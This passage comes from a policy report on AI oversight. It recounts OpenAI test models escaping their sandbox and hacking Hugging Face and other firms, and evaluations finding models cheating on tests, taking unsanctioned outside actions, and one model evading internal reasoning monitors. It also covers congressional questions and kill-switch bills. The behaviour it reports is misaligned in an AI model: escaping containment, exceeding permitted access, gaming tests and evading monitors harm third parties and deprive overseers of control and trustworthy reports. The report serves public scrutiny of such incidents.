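Critics also disagree about what is wrong with it. The Center for American Progress accepts that governments may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to write the rules and the courts to be able to review decisions. RANE, which advises companies on political risk, worries that limits on release will slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that part of it is worth keeping, because a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous would be the basis of any workable system.

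Secrecy is the main obstacle to assessing the 2024 pledge. Outsiders cannot tell what CAISI tested in GPT-5.6, what it found, or whether the thirteen days changed the model.

### What testing before release did not reach

While the government was reviewing GPT-5.6, copies of the model were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack took place during OpenAI's internal test of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. The company had lowered the models' guardrails to measure their full hacking ability.

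The models had to solve a set of difficult security problems. Instead, they escaped through a previously unknown weakness and attacked Hugging Face because it might have held the solutions. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that nobody had told them to do this and that they also hacked other companies.

The dates show that the two processes had little to do with each other. According to Casar's second letter to OpenAI (2026), agents first crossed the company's internet boundary on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, the day after the limited launch, and again on 5 July, but OpenAI let the tests continue both times. CAISI gave its clearance three days after the second alert. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

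There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI understood the alerts before 8 July, or that the government knew of them. Customers did not receive the model in the condition in which it attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, judging by tests the company ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means that OpenAI had better protection for its customers than for its own research, where the models had the most freedom.

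Testers had already noticed the tendency behind the attack. UK AISI found that Sol tried to cheat in 12 percent of samples in its cyber tests, slightly less often than GPT-5.5. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. METR detected so much cheating that it did not trust its usual measurement of the model. OpenAI published these findings on 9 July, the day of the broad release. However, the tests were meant to decide whether the public should have the model, not how OpenAI should contain it.

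The tests themselves could be risky. On 4 August UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during its evaluations. In a separate case at Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, a model reached the internet after being told it had no connection.

The 2024 promise and the June order both concern models headed for public release, so neither dealt with this problem. CAISI's agreements can evidently cover unreleased models, since it has tested some, but a developer has to hand a model over first and may have been running it for weeks by then.

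### OpenAI's account and Casar's questions

In response, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened network isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. It also announced encryption and costly monitoring in August, and the GPT-6 Astra System Card describes an alignment test that Astra-class models must pass before staff can use them.

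OpenAI also built a test based on the incident. It gave models the hardest hacking problems, along with tempting opportunities to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, Sol went for the forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, though OpenAI later added to the card that an absence of failures in tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. It was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when told to try.

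Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House Democrats had sent Altman 23 questions on 10 August. They asked for the logs of the incident, a timeline, the names of the models, and a count of similar events. They also raised OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to release, without certain safeguards against misaligned behaviour, a model that it rated "High" for cyberattack. OpenAI's reason was that the model could not act independently for long periods, though it acknowledged at the time that it had no robust way to measure that ability.

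OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. It referred Casar to its presentation at a security conference, its blog post, and reports by Hugging Face, the software company JFrog, and the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research. Casar called the reply insufficient on 2 September. He wrote that the investigators had been given six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the message boards that agents had been using since May, and whatever happened to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

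His second letter lists nine matters as unanswered:

| What Casar wanted to know | What OpenAI had disclosed |
|---|---|
| How often models had reached the internet without permission | A footnote mentions earlier activity in May and June, without a count |
| Whether monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters reported | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| How OpenAI had rated the models, when, and with what safeguards | Sol's public rating was "High" for cyberattack, but the reply did not cover the models in the test |
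| How often internal models had exceeded their limits in the past year | No figure |
| Whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency | The reply names none |
| The instructions and scoring that the models received | The reports describe them but do not reproduce them |
| Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action | METR left open whether there was a broader pattern |
| What happened to the stolen data and credentials | No answer |
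| Whether OpenAI would guarantee no repeat, and whether it would pursue self-improving AI before it could | New controls, but no guarantee |

Some of these requests were harder to meet than others, since no company could honestly guarantee that nothing similar will ever happen, and publishing full logs might expose weaknesses in other people's software. Those objections don't apply to giving a count of escapes or saying whether OpenAI had told government agencies. The question about agencies bears most directly on the 2024 promise. OpenAI had a formal partnership with CAISI, which was reviewing one of the models involved, but did not tell members of Congress whether it had informed the agency. Casar asked for full answers by 15 September.

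Two bills introduced over the summer would give the government powers that the partnership lacks. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems. The Frontier Act, which Lori Trahan introduced with Jay Obernolte, would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Center for AI Safety. In 2024 Trahan had asked only about delaying a release, but her bill would also cover a model that its developer never meant to release.
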